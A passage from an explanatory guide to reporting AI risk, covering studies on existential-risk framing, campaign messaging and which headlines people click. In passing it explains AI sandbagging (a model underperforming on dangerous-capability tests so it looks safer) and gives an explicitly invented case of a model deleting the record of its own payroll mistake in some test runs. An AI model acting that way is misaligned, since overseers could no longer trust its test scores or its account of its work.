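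Participants answered right after reading, so their answers don't show how long the change lasts. Web search data suggest that interest, at least, can fade quickly. In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked at that time and that the international AI safety summit that November had little effect on them. Searches are a weak guide to opinion, since people can stay worried without looking anything up.

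Heavy coverage also has limits. A June 2025 survey used by Trippenbach and colleagues covered about 2,000 people in each of five countries. When asked an open question about important problems, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, even after more than two years of constant AI news. But when asked specifically about AI's effect on jobs, 57% were concerned. A reporter could therefore use the same poll to support either "public alarmed by AI" or "public has other worries", depending on which question they pick.

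### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

AI researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell argue that warnings about extinction distract from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. If they are right, an accurate story about existential risk could leave the public worse informed overall.

The objection may be that reading about the end of humanity could make people worry less about bias. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three survey experiments with 10,800 people in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

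One group saw five headlines about existential risk, each with a short opening text. A second group saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing similar across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The table compares the people who saw existential-risk headlines with the control group.

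| What participants rated | First result | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, could be chance |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact of present harms if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

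A rise of 0.25 would result if one participant in four moved up by one point and nobody else moved. In June the researchers also asked about catastrophe on a ten-point scale. The rise on that question was 0.31 points, which could be due to chance.

The only sign of distraction in these results is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by luck at the usual 5% threshold. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the threshold, and it did not appear in the larger June experiment. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they had seen. The "do not distract" in the paper's title is a little too strong, because the paper reports only that it found no consistent evidence of distraction.

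The comparison with a control group that saw nothing could hide a small distracting effect of the existential-risk headlines, because reading anything about AI might make people think about its present harms. The experiment also tested only one sitting with five headlines, so it can't show what happens to someone who sees such headlines every day for a year and few about anything else.

The objection may also be about institutions. A funder could move money from research on bias to research on extinction, or a legislature could spend its time on future systems, even if no reader became less worried. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, accepts that the experiments count against distraction in individuals, but regards the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions.

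In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) set out the institutional argument. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet. Its second premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

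Swoboda and colleagues find little support for the first premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry. As for politicians, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues also reject the second premise, because attention to one risk can increase attention to others. They allow for some trade-offs, since removing bias from training data, for example, might do little to prevent extinction.

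Their evidence is mostly examples, though, and one governor's decisions can't show how legislatures in general divide their time. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in AI development because of such risks. Someone could test the claim more directly by checking whether research grants or parliamentary hearings on present harms decline over several years as those on existential risk increase.

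Readers can worry about several things at once, so there is currently no good reason to suppress a sound story on existential risk for fear that it will make them stop caring about bias. But newspapers have limited reporters and front-page space, so an editor with room for three AI stories a week still has to decide what to leave out.

### Informing, mobilising and reassuring

Some writers want to inform people accurately, some want to move them to act, and some want to reassure them. The best frame for one of these aims can be a poor one for another, so it matters which aim researchers used to judge whether a message was "effective".

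The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* reports one of the earliest studies of news about AI and extinction. The Observatory, which campaigns to reduce existential risks, asked 500 American and Dutch participants how likely AI was to cause human extinction within a century, both before and after showing them an article or video. The average answer rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. The study had no control group, and participants who were asked the same question again right after seeing a warning may have guessed which answer the researchers wanted. The study did not measure how long the change lasted, although the Observatory cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted.

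In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more articles and videos on 350 Americans. The average estimate rose by between 4 and 11 percentage points, depending on the item. Items from more trusted outlets usually had more effect, but the items also differed in content, so trust may not have been the reason. The share of participants who mentioned AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction had risen from 6.9% to 12.3% since the first study. The Observatory calls this growth of 178%, but it is 78%, because the new figure is 1.78 times the old one.

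Both studies counted an item as effective for a participant if their estimate rose, and as ineffective if it stayed the same or fell. If someone began at 60%, read a careful article and came down to 10%, the article would have counted as ineffective. That measure makes sense for an organisation trying to raise awareness, but a newsroom that adopted it would be rewarding articles for alarming readers.

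Researchers still use before-and-after designs. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. People who choose to attend a talk on the subject may respond differently from people who come across a headline. This design also can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being asked twice.

The most relevant evidence on mobilising people is a message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organisations. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the participant picked the one most likely and the one least likely to make them act, for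 example by signing a petition.

Jobs ranked first, children also did well, and existential risk ranked last. Existential risk was the weakest or second-weakest theme in most groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six. The method only compares messages with each other, so messages about existential risk might still persuade some people to act. Three sentences are also weak evidence for judging a whole theme. One unpopular message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the mental health score, which was about average without it.

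The test didn't measure whether people understood the risks better or whether they later signed anything. In focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but seldom saw them as a political issue, and often felt retraining was their own responsibility. The result doesn't conflict with the Observatory's, because a warning about extinction can raise someone's estimate of the danger and still give them less reason to contact a politician than a warning about their job would.

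Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with AI's effects on jobs and children, and use the resulting pressure to win rules, such as safety testing and independent audits, that would also reduce catastrophic risks. They acknowledge that this might produce only symbolic measures. A reporter who gets a story about jobs from such a campaign should still check it on its merits, but should also tell readers what else the campaigners hope to achieve.

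The German jobs forecast in the OECD's monitor shows how a report's aim changes its wording. Andrea Nahles, the head of Germany's employment agency, warned that AI could eliminate about 800,000 jobs over 15 years, mainly in services, banking and insurance. New jobs are expected in other sectors, but the entry gives no number for them.

| Aim | Possible headline | What a reader might wrongly conclude |
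|---|---|---|
| Informing | AI may cost Germany 800,000 jobs over 15 years but create others, official says | The gains will match the losses |
| Mobilising | AI threatens 800,000 German jobs. Is yours one of them? | The losses are imminent, and nothing will replace them |
| Reassuring | AI will bring new jobs to Germany, says employment chief | Few people will lose their jobs |

All three headlines have some basis in the forecast. The first is the most accurate, but it could still mislead, so the article should make clear that the number of new jobs is unknown. Adding that 800,000 over 15 years is about 53,000 a year would also help.

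Writing to mobilise or reassure people can be honest. A union can fairly tell bank staff that their sector is among the most exposed, provided it includes the 15-year timeframe. Reassurance is right when people fear something that did not happen, as many did after the story about the Air Force drone. It becomes misleading when the writer moves from saying the event did not happen to claiming it was impossible.

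### A frame that works and still misleads

In August 2025, news organisations reported on the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and the lawsuit that followed. Searches for "AI suicide" rose sharply around the world. Searches for "AI regulation" also rose, from close to zero on Google's scale, which made this the most effective AI story in years by a campaigner's standards.

Trippenbach and colleagues also explain that weeks of coverage of one death can make such deaths seem more common than they are, because people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of an example (the availability heuristic). The researchers still consider vivid stories of present harm useful for making AI a political issue, regardless of how common the harm is.

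Suppose a newsletter reports on a lawsuit over one teenager's suicide, under the subject line "Chatbots are driving teenagers to suicide". Many people would probably open it, and everything in the newsletter might be correct. But the subject line turns one case into a pattern and presents the cause as settled, when that is for the court to decide. "Lawsuit blames chatbot for a teenager's death" still conveys how serious the case is, and it attributes the claim to the lawsuit.

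The article could then list the other cases that reporters have found and explain that nobody knows the rate. To estimate it, researchers would need to know how many vulnerable teenagers use chatbots, how many of them die by suicide and how many would have died anyway. Calling the death "an isolated tragedy" would be no better supported, because the press learns only of cases where somebody read the chat logs and spoke publicly.

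## Writing a headline that people open

"Lawsuit blames chatbot for a teenager's death" is more accurate than "Chatbots are driving teenagers to suicide", but an editor will want to know how many readers it would lose. Publishers have run tens of thousands of A/B tests that let researchers check parts of a psychological theory about what makes people want to read on. In those tests, a single feature of the wording usually changed clicks by less than 10%.

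### Why a gap makes people curious

In 1994 the economist George Loewenstein proposed that people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. The gap bothers them, so they look for the missing information. But they need to know something already to notice it. Someone who has never heard of AI safety tests won't wonder how the latest one turned out, nor will someone who has read the full results. Curiosity should therefore be strongest in people who know some of the story but not all of it.

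*Knowledge Gap Illustrations Spark Curiosity* (Frede, Bardach and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known test of this idea. In 2009, Kang and colleagues gave people 40 trivia questions, such as which instrument was invented to sound like a human singing (the violin). Participants rated how confident they were in their answer to each question and how curious they were to see the correct one. Curiosity peaked when confidence was between 0.45 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, and was lower when people felt sure or had no idea. Several other groups have found the same pattern.

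Curiosity also depends on whether people will need the information, so it does not always peak at a middle level of familiarity. Dubey and Griffiths found that it did when familiar questions were more likely to come up again, but when every question was equally likely to come up again, people were most curious about what they knew least. A headline about an unfamiliar risk might therefore attract readers if it makes clear why they will need to know about it.

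Golman, Loewenstein and colleagues (2021), in *The Demand for, and Avoidance of, Information*, turn the theory into a formula. How much someone wants the answer to a question is the sum of three parts:

desire for an answer = practical value + curiosity + motivated attention

Practical value is how much the answer would help with a decision. Curiosity is the wish to resolve uncertainty. News makes people think more about its subject, so motivated attention is positive if they enjoy thinking about it and negative if they don't.

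In the simplest case, curiosity equals uncertainty multiplied by attention. Suppose a reader doesn't know whether a new AI model passed a safety test. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that it passed, her uncertainty is 1 bit, the largest possible for a yes-or-no question. If she is 90% sure it passed, her uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so with the same attention she is about half as curious. If she never thinks about safety tests, her attention is zero and so is her curiosity, however uncertain she is.

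Attention depends partly on how important a question feels and how recently it came up. Golman and colleagues tested both with people who had failed to solve a picture puzzle. Participants could reveal the solution by clicking a button several times, but they weren't told how many clicks it would take. When that puzzle was usually the only one keeping them from a $2 bonus, 25.4% made all ten clicks, compared with 14.2% when they had usually failed other puzzles too. In another version, which took five clicks, 63.6% reached the solution when they could start clicking immediately and 37.7% when they had to wait a day. By then, the solution could no longer earn anyone a bonus. If news works the same way, a follow-up published within days of an AI incident will attract more readers than a better-researched one published a month later.

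Most earlier studies estimated the size of a gap from people's confidence. Frede and colleagues instead told some people how much they knew. Participants took an 18-question test on elephant conservation in Botswana and then chose whether to read or skip each of six chapters. Before each choice, half of them saw their score on that chapter's three questions. In the second experiment, everyone also knew that they would have to retake the test. The table compares the odds of reading a chapter between people who saw their score and people with the same score who didn't see it. A figure of 2 means that seeing the score doubled the odds.

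| Score on the chapter | First experiment (501 people) | Second experiment (511 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.35 | 2.50, could be chance |
| 33% | 3.18 | 8.33 |
| 67% | 1.19, could be chance | 3.67 |
| 100% | 0.23 | 0.21 |

People who learned they already knew everything in a chapter mostly skipped it, and a score of 33% reliably encouraged reading. The figures for 0% are uncertain, since the first experiment's figure is based on only 50 decisions. These results also exclude more than half of the participants, because they read every chapter or skipped every chapter, but Frede and colleagues found much the same pattern with everyone included. In the first experiment, 30.0% of those who saw their scores read all six chapters, compared with 40.3% of those who didn't. Showing people their scores seems to have changed which chapters they read more than how many.

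Frede and colleagues also cite ten experiments by Metcalfe and colleagues, in which people became more curious when they learned that an answer they had felt sure of was wrong. A headline can use this effect by correcting a false belief, without quizzing readers first. Anyone who still believes the 2023 story about the Air Force drone has a reason to open "The AI drone that killed its operator never existed", and readers who don't open it still learn the main fact.

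### How concrete a headline should be

A curiosity-gap headline withholds the main fact of a story so that people click to learn it, while a summary headline states it. Upworthy, an American site about social issues, was famous for curiosity-gap headlines and reached about 50 million people a month in 2014. One of its early successes was the video "Zach Wahls Speaks About Family", which got 17 million views under the title "Two Lesbians Had a Baby and This is What They Got".

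Whether withholding facts works in general was unclear. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025), in *When curiosity gaps backfire*, list nine published results. Curiosity-gap headlines did worse in three, better in two and no differently from chance in four. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias suspected that the studies disagreed because they sorted headlines into two kinds, although a headline can withhold a little or a lot. They therefore scored each headline for concreteness, meaning how easily a reader can picture what it describes:

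1. Give each name of a person, place or organisation a score of 5.
2. Ignore numbers, punctuation and common words such as "the", but keep pronouns and words such as "this", which often stand in for a missing fact.
3. Look up the remaining words in a list of 40,000 words that people have rated for concreteness. "Tomato" scores 5, "sound" 3.7 and "idea" 1.62.
4. Take the average.

A headline with two names (5 each) and one other word (3.92) scores (5 + 3.92 + 5) / 3 = 4.64. As a check on the method, 176 people rated 320 headlines. Their ratings correlated with the computed scores at 0.61, so the score is a useful but rough guide. About 17% of headlines had to be dropped because the method can't score new words such as "Obamacare". That share would probably be higher in AI news, which is full of recent terms.

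Upworthy had shown randomly chosen visitors different combinations of headline and image. Aubin Le Quéré and Matias compared only headlines that appeared with the same image, which left 8,977 tests with 35,910 headlines. They found that the effect of making one headline more concrete than its rivals depended on how concrete the headlines in that test were on average:

effect = 0.168 − 0.058 × average concreteness of the test

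Making a headline one unit (two standard deviations) more concrete has an effect of 0.168 − 0.058 × the average concreteness of the headlines in the test. In the vaguest test, where the average is 2.06, the effect is about +0.05, which means about 5% more clicks at click-through rates this low. The effect is zero at an average of about 2.9. At 4.41, near the top of the range, it is about −0.09 (Aubin Le Quéré and Matias give −0.08, presumably from unrounded figures).

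| Headlines in the test | Click-through rate of the less concrete headline | Click-through rate of the more concrete headline | Difference per 10,000 viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very vague | 0.86% | 0.91% | 5 more clicks |
| Very concrete | 1.17% | 1.06% | 11 fewer clicks |

This could explain why the earlier studies disagreed. Making a headline vaguer will lose clicks if it was already vague, but gain them if it was very specific. Scoring the headlines from those studies on the same scale would test this more directly.

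Concreteness had no detectable effect on clicks in tests with average concreteness scores between 2.58 and 3.06. Only 8.7% of tests scored below that range and 50.9% scored above it, so Upworthy's headlines were far more often too concrete to get the most clicks than too vague. But the average test scored 3.08, where the formula gives an effect of only −0.01. People who visit a site known for teasing headlines may also like them more than most readers do.

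Upworthy randomly chose who saw which headline, but its editors chose the words. The more concrete headlines may therefore have differed in other ways, such as naming more celebrities. The formula describes the headlines its editors wrote, and it may not predict the effect of replacing one vague word with a specific one.

### Bad news, rival groups and plain words

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) looked at emotion in 22,743 Upworthy trials, of which 12,448 were suitable for comparing headlines. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each added negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. The most common negative words were "wrong", "bad" and "awful". The average click-through rate was 1.39%, so one more negative word would raise clicks from 139 to about 142 per 10,000 viewers.

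The results for fear suggest that frightening headlines about AI may get fewer clicks. A typical increase in words linked to fear lowered the odds of a click by 0.7%, while the same increase in words linked to sadness raised them by 0.7%. Words linked to anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had expected fear and anger to increase clicks, partly because earlier studies had found that both emotions encourage sharing. They suggest that clicking differs from sharing because it is private, whereas people who share a post publicly think about how it makes them look.

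According to the American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (2023), anxious, exciting and hopeful language encourages people to keep reading an article, while sad language discourages them. A sad headline could therefore attract slightly more clicks to an article that people soon stop reading.

Mentioning a social group in a headline increases clicks more than using negative words does. *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, language about group identity alone by 5.9%, and the two together by 9.9%, close to the sum. The largest increase, 14.1%, came from negativity about a group the reader doesn't belong to, compared with 1.6% for negativity about the reader's own group.

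This gives editors an incentive to turn a story about AI risk into one about an enemy. "Tech elites are gambling with your children" would probably get more clicks than "OpenAI ran a cyberattack test with its usual safeguards off". But the first headline replaces a company that readers can hold responsible with a group that includes thousands of people who had nothing to do with the test. Editors face the same temptation to write "China" when the source is about one Chinese company.

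In *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues compared 24,333 pairs of Upworthy headlines and found that "I", "she" and "they" increased clicks, while "we" reduced them. A "she" with no name attached may work partly because readers want to know who she is.

Of the headline features that attract clicks, simple wording reduces accuracy least. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) studied 7,371 headline tests that the Washington Post ran in 2021 and 2022, as well as more than 22,000 from Upworthy. It scored headlines on common words, informal style, readability and length. Simpler headlines got more clicks at both publishers, but the effect was very small. At the Post, the correlation between the difference in simplicity and the difference in clicks was 0.055, so simplicity accounts for about 0.3% of the variation.

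A simple headline doesn't have to be short. Length made no difference at the Post, and longer headlines did better at Upworthy. The Journalist's Resource gives an example from the Post's coverage of an interview with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. "Meghan and Harry are talking to Oprah. Here's why they shouldn't say too much" scored as simpler than "Are Meghan and Harry spilling royal tea to Oprah? Don't bet on it", even though it is one word longer.

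Shulman and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 524 people chose from ten headlines. When the target headlines used simple wording, 69% of participants picked one, compared with 44% when the wording was complex. People also recognised phrases from the simple versions better a few minutes later. Professional writers, including journalists, showed neither pattern, so an editor who finds a complicated headline clear may be a poor judge of how readers will react.

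AI research needs translating into ordinary words more than most subjects do, but the simplest translation can be wrong. "Model sandbags on dangerous-capability evaluations" means that the model scored below its real ability on a test for dangerous skills. "AI fails safety test" is simple, but it suggests that the test found a danger. In fact, scoring below its ability on such a test makes a model look safer than it is. "AI scores below its ability on test for dangerous skills" is longer, but it is accurate and uses ordinary words.

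Editors should be wary of general advice about which headlines get clicks. In *The Language That Drives Engagement*, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) also used Upworthy's headlines, to test features that earlier research and industry guides had recommended. The features affected clicks, but not always in the predicted direction.

### Why people click on bad news and also avoid it

People often avoid information they expect to be unpleasant. Many choose not to learn whether they have HIV, even when the test is free. Investors check their portfolios more when markets are up than down, which economists call the ostrich effect. In an experiment by Golman and colleagues, participants took a test of recognising emotions in faces and could learn their exact score by doing a dull three-minute task. They were more willing to do the task when they expected good news.

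The formula from Golman and colleagues shows how both kinds of behaviour can occur. A threatening headline can make a question feel more important, which increases curiosity, but it can also make the subject more unpleasant to think about. Which effect is stronger depends on the reader. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Reader and headline | Practical value | Curiosity | Motivated attention | Total |
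|---|---|---|---|---|
| An office worker sees a story about an AI scam abroad | 0 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| A translator sees "AI is wiping out translation jobs" | 0 | 5 | −7 | −2 |
| The translator sees "AI is wiping out translation jobs, but court work is growing" | 4 | 5 | −7 | 2 |

The translator is the more curious of the two, but she avoids the story because it is about her own future. Telling her something she can use may lead her to open it, but it must be true. A reporter who has found no growing field of work shouldn't hint at one to make the story easier to open.

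A/B tests also miss much of the news avoidance, because they count only people who come to the site, not those who have stopped reading the news altogether. At a click-through rate of 1.39%, nearly 99 in 100 viewers don't click, so a negative word could attract a few extra readers while putting off many who wouldn't have clicked that day but might have come back the next. The Upworthy Research Archive can't show whether this happened, because it contains only totals for each headline, not data on individual viewers.

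### Are results from 2013 still useful?

Most of this evidence comes from one American publisher, Upworthy, between January 2013 and April 2015. Robertson and colleagues found that Upworthy's click-through rates fell over that period, perhaps because its style was no longer new. Facebook also changed its feed to show people fewer headlines of this kind. *TEA-Time* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) used the archive to study how to predict an effect at one date from trials run at another. One of its two methods was more precise, but it was systematically wrong when time affected results in a way it didn't allow for. So even an estimate based on many trials from 2014 may not hold in 2026.

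The archive also has a technical fault. From June 2013 to January 2014, Upworthy's servers probably stored one version of a page and showed it to everyone for a while before switching to the next, so the headline people saw would have depended on when they arrived. According to Matias (2024), who helped to publish the archive, this may have affected 22% of the tests. Research teams that had used the data repeated their analyses without those tests, and none of their findings changed materially.

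Newer trials partly agree with the old ones. *Koppen met een klik* (2022) examined 2,028 headlines from A/B tests at the Dutch newspaper Algemeen Dagblad. Headlines got more clicks when they stressed something negative, something unusual, the size of an event's impact, or powerful and famous people. smartocto's *Data tell DPG Media which headlines work* describes research led by the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam on four Dutch titles owned by DPG Media. Negative words were again the strongest influence on clicks. Questions and quotations did not help, but details did, so withholding facts does not always attract more clicks. Smartocto sells software for testing headlines, so it has an interest in reporting that wording matters.

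None of these trials has separate results for stories about AI. The Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy* describes a study of about 40 million English-language headlines, which became longer and more negative over 20 years. A negative word may stand out less now that more headlines contain one.

The choice of headline can matter even when average effects are small. In one Upworthy test, two headlines for the same story had click-through rates of 0.21% and 0.92%. But researchers can't predict which headline will get the most clicks. *Effective Headlines of Newspaper Articles in a Digital Environment* studied newsletters from the Dutch company Blendle and found that most clickbait features increased clicks, but that these features alone could not predict how well a headline would do.

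### Four headlines for one test result

Suppose an invented company, Northgate, tests its model Orrin-2 on payroll work at a simulated hospital in Ohio. The testers tell it to finish no matter what. In 12 of 200 runs, or 6%, it makes a mistake and deletes the record of it. When the testers soften the instructions, this happens in none of 200 runs. Here are four ways to write the headline. The scores follow the method of Aubin Le Quéré and Matias, except that the word ratings are rough estimates and "AI" is left out.

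| Type | Headline | Concreteness |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | New concerns about the future of AI | (2.5 + 2 + 2) / 3 = 2.17 |
| Curiosity-gap | An AI made a payroll mistake. See what it did next | (2.5 + 4 + 2.5 + 3 + 2.5 + 2.5) / 6 = 2.83 |
| Summary | Told to finish at any cost, AI deleted record of payroll mistake in 6% of tests | (3 + 3 + 3 + 3.5 + 4.5 + 4 + 2.5 + 4) / 8 = 3.44 |
| Overloaded | Northgate: Orrin-2 deleted payroll log in 12 of 200 runs at simulated Ohio hospital, 0 of 200 under softer prompt | (5 + 5 + 3.5 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 2.5 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 3) / 11 = 4.18 |

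The vague headline doesn't raise any particular question, and its concreteness score of 2.17 is in the range where more concrete headlines get more clicks. It also suggests a general problem with AI, although the source describes one model in one test.

The curiosity-gap headline gives readers just enough information to make them wonder about the rest. But it leaves out the test, the instructions and the 6%, so people may imagine that the AI made its mistake at a real company and then did something much worse.

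The summary headline includes the behaviour, the main condition and how often it happened. It leaves out the result with softer instructions, which the article's first paragraph can supply. It answers the obvious question, so some readers will feel no need to click. Others may still wonder why the model did this in some tests and not in others.

The overloaded headline is the most complete but the hardest to read. It starts with two unfamiliar names and leaves the finding about softer instructions until the end, where many people will miss it. Its high score also shows a weakness in the method. "Log" gets a 5 because people rating the word on its own may well think of a piece of wood.

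An editor would probably choose between the curiosity-gap and summary headlines. Their average score is 3.14, for which the formula gives an effect of 0.168 − 0.058 × 3.14, or about −0.014. A headline one unit more concrete would get about 1.4% fewer clicks, or 137 instead of 139. To detect such a small difference reliably, an editor would have to show each headline to nearly 6 million people.

The real difference could be much larger, since these two headlines differ in more than concreteness. Smartocto reports that across 9,000 tests, the winning headline got nearly 20% more clicks than the original on average. Part of that gain is probably luck, because a headline that happens to do well is more likely to win. With a normal click-through rate of 1.39%, a test with about 28,000 viewers per headline would reliably detect a true difference of 20%.

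It therefore makes sense to test several accurate headlines against each other and leave out misleading ones. A second candidate could be "AI deleted record of its mistake in 6% of tests. One instruction made the difference". Readers learn from it what happened, how often, and that the instructions mattered, but they have to open the story to find out what the instruction was. Those who don't click miss that detail, which the summary headline would have given them. An editor who thinks the detail is essential should keep "told to finish at any cost" and try to get more clicks by using simpler words.

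## Checking what the headline teaches people who read no further

Most people who see a headline don't open the story. *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019* (Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner, 2021) found that American Facebook users clicked on a link roughly 6% of the times they saw one. The rest of the time, they saw only the headline, a picture and perhaps a line of summary.

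Many people also share stories they haven't opened. In 2024 a team led by Penn State researchers published an analysis of more than 35 million links shared on Facebook between 2017 and 2020. According to Penn State, about 75% of the shares came from people who hadn't clicked on the link first. Users did this more with political stories, especially ones close to their own politics.

Some of the 75% may have read the article. Facebook's documentation for the data, *Private environment data tables*, defines a share without a click as one by a user who "did not actually click on the link themselves", so someone who read the article on a newspaper's website and pasted its address into a post would apparently count. The data also leave out links that few people shared, and don't give a separate figure for stories about AI.

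Using an earlier version of the data, which was missing half of American users, Bailey and colleagues put the figure at 42%. The two results may be closer than they look. Bailey and colleagues assumed that the count of "shares" excluded shares without clicks, so they added the two counts to get a total. But Facebook's definition of "shares" covers everyone who shared the link. If that count was already the total, 42.3 of every 57.7 shares, or 73%, were without clicks.

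Survey figures on headline-only reading also need checking before anyone repeats them. Wasike (2026), in *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, cites a 2014 survey as showing that 40% of news readers rarely read past the headline, but later cites the same survey as showing that only 40% read past it.

A misleading headline can do more damage than an outright lie if enough people see it, even when every word is true. Researchers at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania studied headlines from 130 stories about vaccines. CIDRAP reports that factual but misleading Facebook posts reduced people's intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine 46 times as much as false posts that fact-checkers had flagged. The main reason is audience size, according to MIT Sloan. Vaccine headlines got 2.7 billion views, of which flagged posts got about 8 million, or 0.3%.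 The most influential sceptical headline came from the Chicago Tribune and began "A Healthy Doctor Died Two Weeks After Getting a COVID Vaccine". It reached more than a fifth of Facebook's American users. The rest of the headline explained that health officials were still investigating the death, but the order of events already suggests that the vaccine caused it.

### What happens when people do read the article

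An article may not correct what its headline got wrong. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014), in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, tested this with students who read whole articles. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes the first experiment, in which 51 Australian undergraduates read invented news stories. In one story, burglaries had risen slightly in the short term but fallen much more over the long term. Half the students saw the headline "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate" and half saw "Number of Burglaries Going Up". Both headlines were true. Students who had seen the misleading type of headline averaged 46% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 58%.

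The misleading headlines made these students remember less, but didn't lead them to wrong conclusions. Lumley (2014), in *How headlines sometimes matter*, quotes a New Yorker article's explanation that the mismatch was obvious enough for readers to correct for it. The opposite happened with opinion pieces, some of which, according to Big Think, contrasted an expert with an unreliable source on subjects such as genetically modified food. The headline didn't affect what students remembered, but those who saw one about the dangers of such food predicted much higher future public health costs than the evidence supported.

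Stories about future AI risk often quote people who disagree and seldom include a statistic that could settle the disagreement. They may therefore be more like the opinion pieces, where the headline changed readers' conclusions without impairing their memory of the article.

In a second experiment, 47 students read crime reports illustrated with a photo of someone involved. When the headline was about the culprit, they rated photos of victims and prosecutors less favourably. An editor who puts a researcher's portrait under a headline about AI fraud may do the researcher some harm. Both experiments were small, so the effect sizes are uncertain.

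### Accurate, questioning and exaggerated headlines

Two larger experiments compared people who saw only a headline with people who also saw the article. *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning* (Carcioppolo, Lun and McFarlane, 2022) began with 629 American adults and a Cosmopolitan article headlined "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer". The research behind the article had found a modest increase in risk. Participants saw that headline, an accurate one or one phrased as a question. They then answered three questions on what the article reported (recognition) and three that applied it to a new case (comprehension).

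Reading the article raised recognition by 0.73 points out of 3 with the accurate headline and 0.67 with the question headline, but by 0.01 with the exaggerated one. The second experiment did not reproduce this result, which would otherwise suggest that an article can't undo an exaggerated headline at all.

The second experiment had 1,674 participants and three articles, on air pollution, personality and HIV. For the HIV article, the accurate headline was "Researchers eliminated HIV in 30% of test mice". The exaggerated one was "For the first time, researchers eliminated HIV from the genomes of living animals", which misleads by leaving out the mice and the 30%. The table gives average scores out of 3, some of them calculated from differences that Carcioppolo and colleagues report.

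| Headline | Recognition, headline only | Recognition, with article | Comprehension, headline only | Comprehension, with article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Question | 1.1 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Exaggerated | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

People who saw only an accurate headline understood the story almost as well as people who read the whole article with an exaggerated headline. Among people who saw the article, those with the accurate headline still did slightly better, though their lead in comprehension over those with a question headline could be due to chance. Overall, the type of headline explained about 4% of the variation in both recognition and comprehension scores. Whether people saw the article explained 9% of the variation in recognition and 7% in comprehension.

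The scores don't show how many people believed something false. In the second experiment, participants could answer "I do not know", but that counted as wrong, so someone a headline left unsure got the same score as someone it misled. An accurate headline could also give away an answer. For example, participants judged a statement that street pollution wipes out the benefits of exercise "for most people", and the accurate headline mentioned only those over 60.

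The type of headline did not change how much at risk people felt in either experiment. An exaggerated headline about AI might therefore misinform readers without making them more worried about themselves.

### Five ways to mislead without a false word

Readers can draw a false conclusion that a headline only hints at, and such conclusions are hard to correct. In *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports*, Rich and Zaragoza gave some people a crime story that named a man as a suspect and others a version that only implied his guilt. A later correction worked less well on people who had read the implied version. Pacific Standard's *The Unique Danger of Implied Misinformation* reports their tentative explanation that these readers had to work out the cause for themselves.

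The following headlines are invented, and so are the studies behind them.

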